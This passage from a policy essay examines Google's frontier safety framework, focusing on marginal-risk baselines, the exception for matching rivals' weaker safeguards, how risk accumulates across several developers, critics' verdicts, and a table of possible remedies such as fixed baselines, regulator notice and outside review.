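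Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and warn that under post-AI baselines each model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Google uses a pre-AI baseline for its misuse CCLs, but the warning applies when it takes rivals' models into account in accepting a risk, because that is a post-AI baseline.

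Other researchers had raised this problem before Google first wrote about competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether a company's baseline should include its competitors' systems. If companies also counted the systems they expected competitors to release, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the inconsistent use of baselines as an unsolved problem and repeats the concern that absolute risk could rise undetected.

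### Risk that belongs to nobody

A reader of *marginal risk is bs* challenged the essay's first estimate that one developer out of three to ten would account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is then

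(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3 per cent.

With only two developers, the figure would be 86.4 per cent, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The essay's author accepted the correction.

The correction helps a developer justify joining the race, but it also exposes a weakness in using marginal risk to assign responsibility. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points to the danger from the other two. Those contributions add up to less than 9 of the total 89 points. If each developer is responsible only for what it adds to the others, no developer is responsible for the remaining 80 or so points, even though the three together cause all 89.

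Williams and colleagues use an example about asbestos to explain how courts have handled a similar problem. A worker has been employed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues do not give a full legal analysis, but they suggest that an AI company could be in a particularly weak position if it had recognised a risk, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

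### The verdicts, and what can be said for Google

Most published criticism has addressed the practice across the industry, not Google alone. Williams and colleagues conclude that companies should not treat comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. *marginal risk is bs* is much harsher, calling the way people use the concept of marginal risk in AI debates "reasonableness-washing". MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, examined five frameworks, including Google's version 2.0, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and concluded that their mechanisms "leave dangerous gaps". That judgement covers the frameworks as a whole, so better wording about competitors would probably not do much to reassure someone who shares it.

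The Frontier Model Forum was more neutral, quoting Google's adoption condition next to other companies' clauses and calling the choice of baseline an open question. A GovAI team member, reviewing version 3.1 in a personal capacity, judged it a meaningful improvement overall.

Google could say that an explicit exception is more honest than an absolute promise that a company breaks under pressure. Anthropic's early commitment to pause alone, which it dropped in February 2026, shows that firm promises do not always last. Readers of Google's version 2.0 at least knew that the company might not act by itself. This is a good reason to write exceptions down, but not to use them silently. Readers of version 3.1 know that Google may match a rival's security, but they will not learn when it has done so.

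A better defence is that marginal risk is the sensible measure for some decisions. Williams and colleagues call it generally sensible, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* prefers it where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyber attacks, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms. They need to do so because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart disease is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. If Google has to spend its next $100 million on either stronger protection for a model that criminals can easily replace or better monitoring of one they can't, it should compare what each option would change. That comparison doesn't show whether the total danger is tolerable.

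The Forum adds a practical objection to fixed baselines. A developer that kept to a historical standard while others did not could fall behind, and might be unable to sustain the standard without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard set in 2023 becomes less informative each year.

Google can also point out that it withdrew the adoption condition, its most sweeping sentence. Critics who quote it as current policy are out of date, though Williams and colleagues, who criticised the practice, noted the withdrawal. The problems with judging rivals and with accumulating risk remain, because they arise from the comparison rules, which are still in force.

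### Which remedies would help

| Objection | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small increases accumulate | A fixed baseline, with a limit on the total | Who acts when other companies have already exceeded the limit |
| Google could use the exception in secret | Notice to the public or to a regulator | Whether Google judged the rival correctly |
| Google may misjudge rivals or favour itself | A check by outsiders with access to both models | How much risk is acceptable |
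| One careless developer lowers the standard for all | A minimum level that does not depend on rivals | The competitive cost of keeping to it |

A fixed baseline would be the most demanding change. Google already uses one to decide whether a model is dangerous, so whenever it accepts a risk, it could report the increase in risk over a world without generative AI alongside the increase over the world as it is. Google could still release a model that adds little to existing risk, but readers would see how much risk is left out when the model is compared only with today's world. If other companies had already made the total risk unacceptable, Google could not bring it back down by restraint alone, which is why Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it reaches that point.

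Public notice is the most direct answer to the escape-hatch charge, and OpenAI has promised it for one of its own exceptions. But it has a drawback that neither company discusses. If Google announced that it had relaxed its safeguards because a named rival's model was poorly protected, it would tell criminals which model to use, and not knowing this may be one of the few things holding them back. Announcing weaker security for its own weights could also attract thieves. Google could avoid both problems by informing a government body at once and publishing the fact later, without the details. It currently aims to inform governments about unmitigated dangers, but that would probably not cover a model it had judged acceptable because of a rival's weak safeguards.

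An outside check is the best answer to misjudgement, since no company can see enough of its competitors to compare models well. An evaluator that tests models from several developers could judge whether two are equally capable and which is easier to misuse. According to the review of version 3.1, Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google says only that it may involve outside experts as needed. Requiring an external opinion whenever Google relies on a rival's model to justify a release would extend that commitment modestly, and would place no burden on Google when it did not use the exception.

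The Frontier Model Forum suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current level across the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards to make that comparison possible. Google's security rule resembles the first part, but Google has not firmly committed to the second. Even the full proposal would not prevent a decline, because if standards fell across the industry, companies could lower their own to match and still comply.

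A minimum level would prevent that, and the security levels Google recommends to the whole field already provide most of one. If Google removed the comparison with other models from its own security test, "2+" would become a real minimum for its models at the misuse CCLs. Google could still cite a rival's weak safeguards when deciding how widely to release a model, but not when deciding how well to secure it.
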